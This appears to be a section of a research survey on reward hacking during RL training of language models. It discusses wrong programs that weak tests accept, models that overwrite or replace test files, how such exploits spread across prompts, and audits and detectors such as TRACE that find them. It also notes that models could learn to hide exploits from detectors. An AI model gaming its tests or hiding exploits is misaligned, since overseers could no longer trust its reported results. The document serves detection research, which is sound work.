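### Wrong programs that the base model already wrote

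Some exploits don't look like cheating because they are ordinary programs with a bug that the tests miss every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models learn to produce more of these programs. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five used about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Each run lasted 400 steps, and the two groups differed only in their tests.

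The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but had little effect on performance on new tasks. Models trained with the stronger tests scored 0.2 points higher on those tasks, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. About 48% were wrong (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). The rest reflected problems with the tests.

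The share of accepted wrong programs was at its long-run level from the first steps and didn't grow, even when training continued to twice as many steps. The base models already produced the same wrong outputs, and there were no signs of deliberate cheating. Zhang concludes that training kept and rewarded mistakes the models already made and didn't teach them new ones. The evidence about the base models is exploratory, not preregistered. Repeating the experiment with two other model families gave similar results, but all three models were small and the tasks were short, so larger models or longer runs might behave differently.

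Before training, Zhang had also sampled 16 programs per task from the base model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. This count predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, or 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. For this kind of exploit, weak tests therefore matter independently of how hard the task is.

### How an exploit spreads to other prompts

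Some exploits spread between prompts through the parameters that all prompts share. Li and colleagues studied this with their small multiplication transformer, for which they could compute the exact probability of every response. Each of the 64 prompts is a product of two digits from 2 to 9, with 100 possible two-digit answers. The verifier accepted the correct answer to each prompt and one wrong answer.

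The experiment varied how many prompts had the same wrong answer accepted by the verifier, ranging from a different one for each prompt to the same one, such as 97, for all 64. The verifier had the same number of errors at both extremes. The researchers had included a few of the accepted wrong answers in the base model's training data, so the model already gave them occasionally.

| Model | Exploits among accepted answers | True accuracy |
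|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| Trained, each prompt accepts a different wrong answer | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| Trained, all prompts accept the same wrong answer | 16.0% | 84.0% |

These are averages over ten runs. Results in the last row ranged from 2% to 56%, and their median was below the base model's rate. The effect was much clearer with sampled GRPO in groups of 8. The share of exploits fell by 10 points when each prompt had its own accepted error and rose by 66 points when all prompts shared one. It switched from falling to rising when about 27% of prompts accepted the same error.

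To check that shared parameters were responsible, Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of the transformer on each of the 64 prompts, starting every copy from the same base model. With separate copies, the number of prompts accepting the same error made almost no difference. When all prompts accepted the same error, the copies ended with 95.9% accuracy and fewer exploits than the base model.

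### Which prompts push an exploit up or down

The formula for learning across prompts explains the result. For an exploit h, the part of the formula that comes from the same response on another prompt x′ is

K × π(h | x′) × (r(x′, h) − V(x′))

K is the tangent kernel for h on the two prompts, and V(x′) is the pass rate on x′. A prompt on which the exploit passes pushes it up by 1 − V, and one on which it fails pushes it down by V.

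| Pass rate on the other prompt | If it accepts the exploit | If it rejects the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.99 | −0.01 |
| 50% | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 90% | +0.10 | −0.90 |

The table leaves out K and π(h | x′), which multiply every entry. It shows that never-solved prompts are lopsided. If they accept an exploit, they push it up almost as hard as possible, but if they reject it, they barely push it down. With sampled groups, the downward push is exactly zero whenever every rollout fails. A training set with many prompts that the model can't solve therefore offers little resistance to an exploit that works elsewhere. (Li and colleagues don't test this separately, but it follows from their formula.)

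If K, the pass rate and the exploit's frequency are the same on every prompt, the exploit becomes more common when the share of prompts that accept it is larger than the pass rate. An exploit that works on 60% of prompts would spread while the model passes less than 60% of the time and then decline. Li and colleagues caution that this is only one of several effects of similar size, so the comparison indicates the direction of change but not an exact threshold.

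The result also depends on how often the base model makes the shared error on each prompt. In another control, the researchers trained a base model to make the error about equally often on all prompts and varied only which prompts accepted it. Training with shared parameters suppressed the error as long as some prompts rejected it. Even when half the prompts accepted it, the share of exploits ended about 7 points lower than in a model with separate parameters for each prompt. In the main experiment, the base model made each error mostly on the prompts that accepted it, so few rejections suppressed the error, and exploits increased more gradually as more prompts shared it.

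At larger step sizes, training increased even errors that only one prompt accepted, although widely shared errors still did better in every setup where training converged. A strong penalty for moving away from the base model did not help. When each prompt had its own accepted error, the penalty kept exploits at the base model's rate, whereas training without it reduced them. Accuracy was 82.1% with the penalty and 97.8% without it.

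### Two verifier fixes with different results

A wrong answer that the verifier accepts on many prompts can be much more harmful than the same number of errors with a different answer on each prompt. Li and colleagues showed this with a verifier that accepted two wrong answers on each of 64 prompts, one shared by all the prompts and one specific to that prompt. They compared a patch that removed the shared answer with a patch that removed all the specific ones, so each patch removed 64 errors.

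| Step size | Accuracy advantage of removing the shared error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8 points | 4 to 13 |
| 0.003 | 38 points | 22 to 55 |

An audit that only counts errors would rate the patches equally. The training reward wouldn't show the difference either, because it was at least 97.3% with both.

Learning across prompts explains only part of the gap. With separate parameters for each prompt, a gap of 6 points remained because the base model gave the shared error more often. Subtracting those 6 points leaves about 32 points attributable to shared parameters at the larger step size, but only 2 at the smaller one, and a 2-point difference could be chance.

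Li and colleagues suggest that this may be why earlier studies disagree. The errors in Zhang's tests are specific to each task, while rewriting the test file in Countdown-Code works on every puzzle, and the LeetCode loophole was open on every problem. No one has measured how widely the models shared these errors in any of those experiments, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Zhang also found that the share of wrong programs stayed level, but Li and colleagues' model predicts a decline for errors that are accepted on few prompts. The exploits in their own experiments were identical two-digit answers planted in the base model, whereas the same trick in a real program can take many forms.

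### Traits that spread because they come with reward

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats exploits as one case of a more general process. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, and substitutes reward for reproductive success. In a small GRPO simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions each, traits that correlated with reward became more common even though the reward function ignored them. Replacing the tests in a correct LeetCode solution could spread in the same way.

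*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework meant to identify which training pressures make a trait more common and how strong each one is. The researchers checked it on several training setups and models. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as looking for whatever earns reward. This prediction resembles Li and colleagues' result, but it concerns a general strategy rather than a single wrong answer.

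*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly predicts that the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to come to dominate. But the reasoning has to start with some positive probability. If no response has a trait, the trait's covariance with reward is zero, so selection can't make it more common.

### Where the first exploit comes from

Reward can explain why an exploit becomes common, but not why it first appears. Until the model samples an exploit, a prompt it has never solved produces only all-failure groups, even if its verifier has a loophole.

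In the LeetCode experiment, chance was probably enough for the model to find the exploit. Before training, Qwen3-4B tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of its responses. At that rate, 256 or more rollouts per step would produce an attempt at least every four steps or so on average, so the model would have tried the exploit many times before it became common.

Countdown-Code shows that exploits can also come from earlier training data. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept those that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were exploits. The stronger model had sometimes produced exploits when it couldn't find a solution, and filtering only by test results didn't remove them.

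They then took models that had not learned the exploit, trained them to imitate these solutions, and applied reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's exploit rate was close to zero when reinforcement learning began and above 96% when it ended. When the researchers removed the exploits from the imitation data and repeated the reinforcement learning, the rate stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles without the exploit. The contaminated examples were therefore a cause of the later exploits, even though they had barely changed the model's behavior before reinforcement learning. But Llama-3.1-8B hardly used the exploit even after imitating the same data.

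The first exploit in a run and the first exploit on a particular prompt can have different causes. If the model attempts an exploit in 0.09% of responses, a group of 16 has only a 1.4% chance of containing an attempt. If 1,000 never-solved prompts each get one group, about 14 of them will produce an attempt by chance. But if reward on those prompts and on others raises the attempt rate to 20%, a new group of 16 has a 97% chance of containing one. Most of the remaining prompts would then get their first success from an exploit the model had learned on other prompts.

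## A per-prompt check of reward against the base model

A ceiling check flags prompts whose training reward is higher than the base model's pass@k would predict. When every attempt in a group fails, the group provides no reward gradient. The check can therefore be narrowed to successes on prompts where all earlier attempts failed, because reward on the same prompt cannot explain those successes.

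### From average reward to first successes

Suppose two prompts both end a run with a 95% success rate. The base model solved one of them in 5% of attempts and failed the other in all 128 attempts. GRPO reinforces successes, which explains the improvement on the 5% prompt, because more than half of its groups of 16 would have contained a success from the start. On the never-solved prompt, this explains the climb from the first success to 95%, but not the first success itself.

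An average over all prompts hides such cases. If the base model can solve 75% of the prompts within 128 attempts, an average training reward of 61% looks unremarkable, even when part of it comes from prompts in the other 25%. The final reward on a single prompt is also a poor guide. It can end at 95% after one lucky success, or at 5% after the model has learned a lot from other prompts.

The check therefore examines the first rewarded response on each never-solved prompt. Under ordinary GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward, that response must come from luck, learning from other prompts, or drift, and each cause should have different observable effects.

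### The procedure

1. Sample the base model on every training prompt, using the training run's prompt text, temperature, token limit and verifier.
2. Mark the prompts on which the verifier accepted nothing as never solved.
3. During training, save the first rewarded response on each never-solved prompt, together with the training step and the rest of its group.
4. Draw a fresh base-model sample on the never-solved prompts, with as many attempts per prompt as training made.
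5. Compute the log-probability of each first rewarded response under the base model and under the checkpoints that came before it.
6. Repeat the run without a random half of the never-solved prompts, and test the new model on them.
7. Repeat the run with rewards that do not depend on correctness.
8. Run hidden tests on the first rewarded responses, and read them.

### Deciding which prompts are never solved

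The first base sample takes a lot of compute, but most prompts don't need all of its attempts. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) describes a way to count solvable questions with less compute, by giving every question one attempt and then giving more only to those still unsolved. This yields the same list of never-solved prompts as giving every prompt the full number of attempts, but a rougher estimate of p for prompts that are solved early.

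Failed base attempts also need sorting into wrong answers and unfinished ones. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026; not the Yang who tested the pass@k crossovers) compared 20 publicly released models with the models they started from. Some of the gain in physics came from problems that the base model never solved in eight attempts, running out of tokens at least once. These problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain where the base model usually finished within the training limit, and about a third where it often did not. A first success on such a prompt may only mean that the model has learned to finish within the token limit.

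Strict grading causes a similar problem. When Shan Yang regraded rejected physics answers with a more lenient judge, 10% to 17% of those from models with 4 to 32 billion parameters turned out to be right. Regrading a sample of the base model's failures would show how many prompts are on the list only because of answer format.

For agents that use tools, the limit on tool calls has to match as well. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, point out that some questions need a second search whose wording depends on the result of the first. An agent limited to one search may fail such a question however often it tries, so a base model with a lower limit than the trained one would seem to have many more prompts that it never solves.

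If the dataset contains the same problem in two different wordings, reward on one counts as reward on another prompt, even though training on either one is practice on the same problem. Grouping near-identical problems before the run avoids this.

### Counting first successes against luck

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, already log something close to first successes. They define a prompt's time-to-first-positive as the first training step at which an evaluation contains a correct response. They also count transitions from no successes to at least one between consecutive evaluations. A prompt that the model solved, missed and then solved again can therefore count as a new success, so an audit should keep each prompt's whole history.

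Their experiment shows how many of these transitions can reverse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on a fixed set of 1,024 prompts, then returned to the step with the most transitions and continued from there again. Two continuations shared the same weights, optimizer state and data order, and differed only in random sampling. With 64 attempts per prompt, one gained successes on 120 prompts and lost them on 116, and the other gained about 118 and lost about 103, averaged over three runs each. Repeated sampling of rarely solved prompts would produce similarly balanced gains and losses.

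In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues continued training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct five times from one checkpoint. About 15% of the 696 prompts without a success at that checkpoint gained one. Another run from the same checkpoint with the learning rate set to zero would show how many of those prompts the unchanged model would also have solved.

The fresh base sample serves the same purpose for a whole run. It has to be new because these prompts were selected for having no successes in the first sample. Song and colleagues matched the two sampling budgets this way when they compared questions solved during training with questions solved by the base model. Ruling out luck on a single prompt can take about 58 base samples per training rollout, but comparing totals across many prompts takes only one per rollout. Extra money for sampling is better spent on more prompts than on more attempts at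 each, since Yang found that adding prompts raises statistical power far more in paired comparisons like this one.

A surplus over the base sample is a net figure, because training makes some never-solved prompts easier and others harder. The totals can therefore be equal even if training had an effect. A first success is certain to be luck only if it comes in the first batch of a run, before any update.

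In Shan Yang's study, most of a trained model's apparent gains over its base model disappeared with more sampling. The trained model solved 121 physics problems that the base model had answered wrongly in all eight attempts. Given 56 more attempts, the base model solved 87 of them. Of the other 34, 22 no longer separated the two models after further sampling, 9 differed only in the form of the answer, and 3 held up. A reading of 23 similar cases at other token limits found 2 more, so 5 of 144 apparent gains held up. Shan Yang had kept only physics problems that another model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, solved at least sometimes, which limited how many real gains could appear.

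Zhai and colleagues report a more positive result for agents, but the numbers are small. On 100 questions that need linked searches, the trained agent solved five that the base agent had failed in all 64 attempts, and failed one that the base agent had solved. If each of these six questions had been equally likely to favor either agent, a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time.

### Scoring the first rewarded response

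If training gradually made a solution more likely, its log-probability should rise across the checkpoints before it first appeared. If the solution appeared by luck, its log-probability should stay roughly flat over those checkpoints.

The score should be the solution's total log-probability rather than its perplexity, which is the more common measure. Perplexity is based on the average log-probability per token, so one very unlikely token can have little effect on it in a long solution. Suppose a solution has 300 tokens with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.001. Its perplexity is 1.03. Raising the unlikely token's probability to 0.99 would lower the perplexity only to 1.01, but it would make the whole solution about a thousand times more likely.

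This limits what perplexity studies can establish about new solutions. Yue and colleagues found that trained models' responses have low perplexity under the base model, similar to the responses the base model is most likely to produce. Nguyen and colleagues found that this tendency strengthens during training. Both results describe typical responses, while a first success is by definition unusual. *SAGE* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that new kinds of solution appear as high-perplexity outliers, but its perplexity analysis covers only two geometry problems.

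Comparing solution routes has a similar weakness. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), 12.7% of a trained model's responses followed a route absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. However, a route that the base model takes 5% of the time would be missing from 16 responses 44% of the time.

The log-probability curve is also biased. A response sampled from a checkpoint tends to have a higher log-probability there than under the base model, whether or not it is correct, because the average gain is the checkpoint's KL divergence from the base model, which cannot be negative. Subtracting the average gain of the failed responses in the same group corrects for this. If the success has gained 48 units since the start of the run and the failures have gained 11 on average, the difference of 37 is better evidence than the 48.

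The probability of a single correct response is also only a lower bound on p, because the prompt has many possible solutions. For the few prompts that matter most, p can be measured directly by drawing a thousand new responses from the last checkpoint before the first success.

### Reruns that separate other prompts from drift

Leaving prompts out of training shows what the model can learn without reward on them. Removing a random half of the never-solved prompts takes one run, whereas removing them one at a time would take hundreds. The researcher then samples the new model on the removed prompts as often as the original run did, without training on the results.

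If failed groups provide no gradient, the omitted prompts should yield about as many first successes as before, because reward on them could not have contributed. If they yield far fewer, the failed groups may have provided a signal, for example through a length penalty. Another possibility is that once the model starts to succeed on some never-solved prompts, training on those successes helps it solve others. In either case, success rates after the first success should differ between the runs, since only the original run could reinforce successes on these prompts.

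One of Shan Yang's experiments suggests that this difference can be large. Repeated training of an 8-billion-parameter model on 60 hard physics problems raised its success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but did not raise its success rate on the other 293 hard problems. That run lasted at most 60 updates, so longer training might transfer more.

The control for drift needs rewards that don't depend on correctness. Rewards can be shuffled among the rollouts of each group rather than assigned by coin flip, which would give all-failure groups a gradient. After shuffling, a group with two successes still has two rewarded rollouts, now chosen at random, and an all-failure group still has only zero rewards. The control is imperfect because shuffled rewards add noise, which can damage a model by itself, as in Chaudhry's random-reward run.

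| Measurement | Luck | Other prompts | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First successes in a fresh base sample | About as many as in training | Fewer than in training | Fewer than in training |
| Log-probability of the response before it appeared, relative to failures | Flat | Rising | Rising |
| Success rate on prompts left out of training | Stays near the base model's | Rises | Rises |
| First successes with shuffled rewards | About as many as in the base sample | About as many as in the base sample | More than in the base sample |
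| If the response is an exploit | The base model uses the same trick about as often | The trick earned reward elsewhere first | The trick also spreads with shuffled rewards |

The table assumes that other prompts and drift help. Either can also hurt, in which case the differences have the opposite sign.

### An invented example

The following run and all its results are invented. A team trains a small model on 2,000 programming problems with GRPO and an all-or-nothing reward. Each step uses 50 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and the run makes four passes over the data. That comes to 160 steps, 64 rollouts per prompt and 128,000 rollouts in total.

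The team samples 16 attempts from the base model on every prompt, then 112 more on each of the 800 prompts still unsolved. This leaves 500 prompts that the base model never solved. During training, the model solves 150 of them for the first time. The average reward rises from 38% to 61%, which is still well below the 75% of prompts that the base model solved within 128 attempts, so comparing the average with that ceiling does not reveal the new successes.

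In a fresh sample of 64 attempts at each of the 500 prompts, the base model succeeds at least once on 40 prompts. A model trained with shuffled rewards does so on 46. The following counts come from hidden tests and a reading of the first rewarded response on each prompt.

| First rewarded response | Unchanged base model | Shuffled rewards | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid solution | 31 | 35 | 93 |
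| Wrong program that the tests miss | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Program that replaces the tests | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Total | 40 | 46 | 150 |

Luck would account for about 40 of the 150 first successes. The 6 extra successes with shuffled rewards are within the sampling error, so there is no clear sign of drift. That leaves a surplus of roughly 110, most of which probably comes from other prompts. The surplus consists of about 62 valid solutions, 45 programs that replace the tests, and 3 wrong programs, which could easily be chance.

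One case shows how the log helps. On a scheduling problem, the model fails 32 times in the first two passes, then gets its first reward at step 96 with a response that replaces the tests. The log-probability of that response has risen by 48 since the start of the run, compared with 11 for the failures in its group. By then the same method had earned reward on 31 other prompts, so the model probably learned it there.

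The team also repeats the run without 250 of the never-solved prompts. In the original run, 76 of these had a first success, and the final average success rate over all 250 was 21%. In the new run, the model succeeds at least once on 70 of them when tested, but the final average is only 4%. The similar counts support the claim that reward on these prompts did not produce their first successes. The gap between 21% and 4% shows how much that reward improved success rates afterwards.

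| Part of the audit | Rollouts |
|---|---|
| First base sample | 121,600 |
| Fresh base sample | 32,000 |
| Run without 250 prompts, including tests on them | 128,000 |
| Run with shuffled rewards | 128,000 |
| Total | 409,600 |

The audit takes 3.2 times as many rollouts as the run it examines: 1.2 times for the two base samples and 2 times for the repeated runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used about 9,000 A100 GPU-hours for 19.3 million rollouts, with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. At that rate, the whole audit would take about 190 GPU-hours, and the base samples alone about 70. A large laboratory could hardly repeat its main training run twice, but it could run short continuations from a saved checkpoint, as Zhu and colleagues did.

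### TRACE: how early the answer is available

Hidden tests can't catch an exploit if they have the same weakness as the verifier, as when a prompt gives the answer away. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for such cases, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). It relies on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem.

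TRACE cuts off a model's written reasoning at several points, such as 10%, 20% and 30% of its length, and forces the model to answer immediately. For mathematics, it samples five answers at each point and averages their rewards. The score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of reasoning used. A model that solves the problem usually needs most of its reasoning, so its average reward stays low until late. A model that copies a leaked answer can earn the reward almost from the start.

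TRACE's threshold is the average score of the model before reinforcement learning, so it also compares the trained model with a starting model, but it compares effort instead of success rate. This suits never-solved prompts quite well. The starting model has no successes on them, so the threshold has to come from easier prompts, which usually need less reasoning. A legitimate first success on a hard prompt should therefore score below the threshold, and a score above it is suspicious.

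Wang and colleagues tested TRACE on models they had trained with planted loopholes. In one, the question number was the correct answer, and in another the verifier accepted any negative number. They compared TRACE with using a larger language model to check the reasoning for cheating. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of exploits found with the share of alarms that were correct, and equal 1 for a perfect detector.

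| Task and loophole | TRACE | Model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answer in the prompt | 0.88–0.96 | 0.52–0.76 |
| Mathematics, faulty verifier | 0.88–0.96 | 0.39–0.83 |
| Programming, solution in the prompt | 0.59–0.65 | 0.05–0.16 |
| Programming, faulty verifier | 0.59 | 0.46 |

The planted loopholes were simple and often available on every problem, so subtler ones may be harder to find. If the starting model already exploits a loophole, the threshold is too high. Multiple-choice questions cause trouble because a model can guess the answer early without using a loophole. If a model skips its reasoning, TRACE has nothing to cut short. TRACE would probably also miss a wrong derivation that happens to reach the right number, since the early answers would vary. Wang and colleagues expect that penalizing high scores during training would teach models to hide their exploits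 from TRACE.

### Estimating exploits too rare to sample

A base sample with no exploits doesn't show that the base model never exploits. EleutherAI tried to estimate very low exploit rates with importance sampling, which draws from a model that exploits more often and then corrects for the difference. If q is the probability that this other model writes an opening y, and π is the probability that the model under study writes it, the estimate is the average of

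E × π(y | x) / q(y | x)

where E is 1 if the model under study exploits the problem after that opening, and 0 if it doesn't.

The researchers needed openings that led to exploits but still looked natural to the model. They trained a copy of the model on exploits without reasoning, let the copy write its own reasoning, and used the first words of that reasoning as openings. They tested the estimates on GPT-OSS-20B while fine-tuning it to imitate exploits, and measured the true rates by ordinary sampling.

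| Training step | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

Early estimates were too low by factors of several hundred to about 100,000, so a low estimate can't show that the base model couldn't have produced an exploit. All three estimates from step 76 onward were above 100%, which is impossible for a rate.

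The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. From the first few checkpoints, the slope separated the exploit types that later became common from those that didn't, with an AUC of 0.90 at the earliest cutoff and 1.00 at the next (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The log-probability of ready-made example exploits scored 0.50 and 0.45, which is a reason to score the model's own responses rather than examples written by someone else. But the prediction task had only 16 cases and was easy, since it mostly required telling a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. EleutherAI has not shown that the trend predicts exploits within a reinforcement learning run.

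The estimates were low because the openings were about exploiting the problem, while most early exploits came from innocent-looking reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code. At step 15, 62.5% of the 56 observed exploits had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. By step 44, the share had fallen to 16.7% of 192 exploits. Anyone who reads first successes only for stated intent would therefore miss many of the earliest ones.

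### Choosing which prompts to leave out

*SimHack* is a simulator that ranks prompts by how much exploits on them encourage exploits on other prompts, and this ranking can be used to choose prompts for a rerun. It gives each prompt three probabilities, for a correct response, an exploit and anything else. From records of real runs, it learns how a rewarded response on one prompt changes these probabilities on the others. On problems where the model could see some of the tests, the top-ranked prompt had a response that returned stored answers for a few inputs. Rerunning without the highest-ranked prompts would test whether they started the spread.

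Deng, Bie and Ponomareva built the simulator to predict when exploits reach half of all rollouts. Trained on ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the typical timing for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%. The timing varied a lot between real runs that differed only in random seed, and a higher exploit rate before training did not always mean that exploits reached half of rollouts sooner. Anyone who relies on one rerun for an audit could therefore mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the missing prompts.

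### Where the check fails

The check does not cover exploits on prompts that the base model already solves, so it could miss many of the correct LeetCode solutions that also replaced the tests. It also misses wrong programs that the base model already writes, because the weak verifier accepts them in the base sample, which keeps the prompt off the list. Running hidden tests on the base sample would put these prompts on a separate list. For the rest, an audit needs to run hidden tests on a random sample of all rewarded responses.

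The check flags real learning as well as exploits. It would have flagged the DELTA puzzles that the model suddenly learned to solve, and the large graphs that another model mastered after practicing on smaller ones. Having more first successes than expected is a reason to read the responses, but it doesn't show whether they are valid.

When training uses hints or partial credit, we can no longer assume that reward on a never-solved prompt could not have helped. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes a method that gives the model the opening of a solution and adjusts its length until the model succeeds at a chosen rate, so prompts the model always failed without help gain a reward gradient. NAPO, the training method of Zhu and colleagues, penalizes failed responses differently depending on how much of their uncertainty comes early, so groups in which every response fails also have a gradient.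 In these runs, the comparison with a fresh base sample still measures luck and the hidden tests still detect exploits, but a surplus could come from reward on the prompt itself.

### Has anyone run the whole check?

No published study appears to have run this check. Song and colleagues matched the base sample to the training budget, but they counted solved questions without tracing the cause of each first success. Shan Yang resampled the base model and read the solutions that remained, but mostly for test problems and finished models. Other researchers have trained without the hard problems or with random rewards, but each used a different setup, so their results can't be combined to explain where a run's first successes came from.

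Deng, Bie and Ponomareva plan to release the data behind *SimHack*, which could make a first attempt at this check much easier. The data cover 325 runs, many of which repeat the same settings with different seeds, and include every step's rollouts, rewards and exploit labels. The reward would complicate the analysis, because it gives 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for passing, so a group without a passing program can still have a gradient toward code that compiles.
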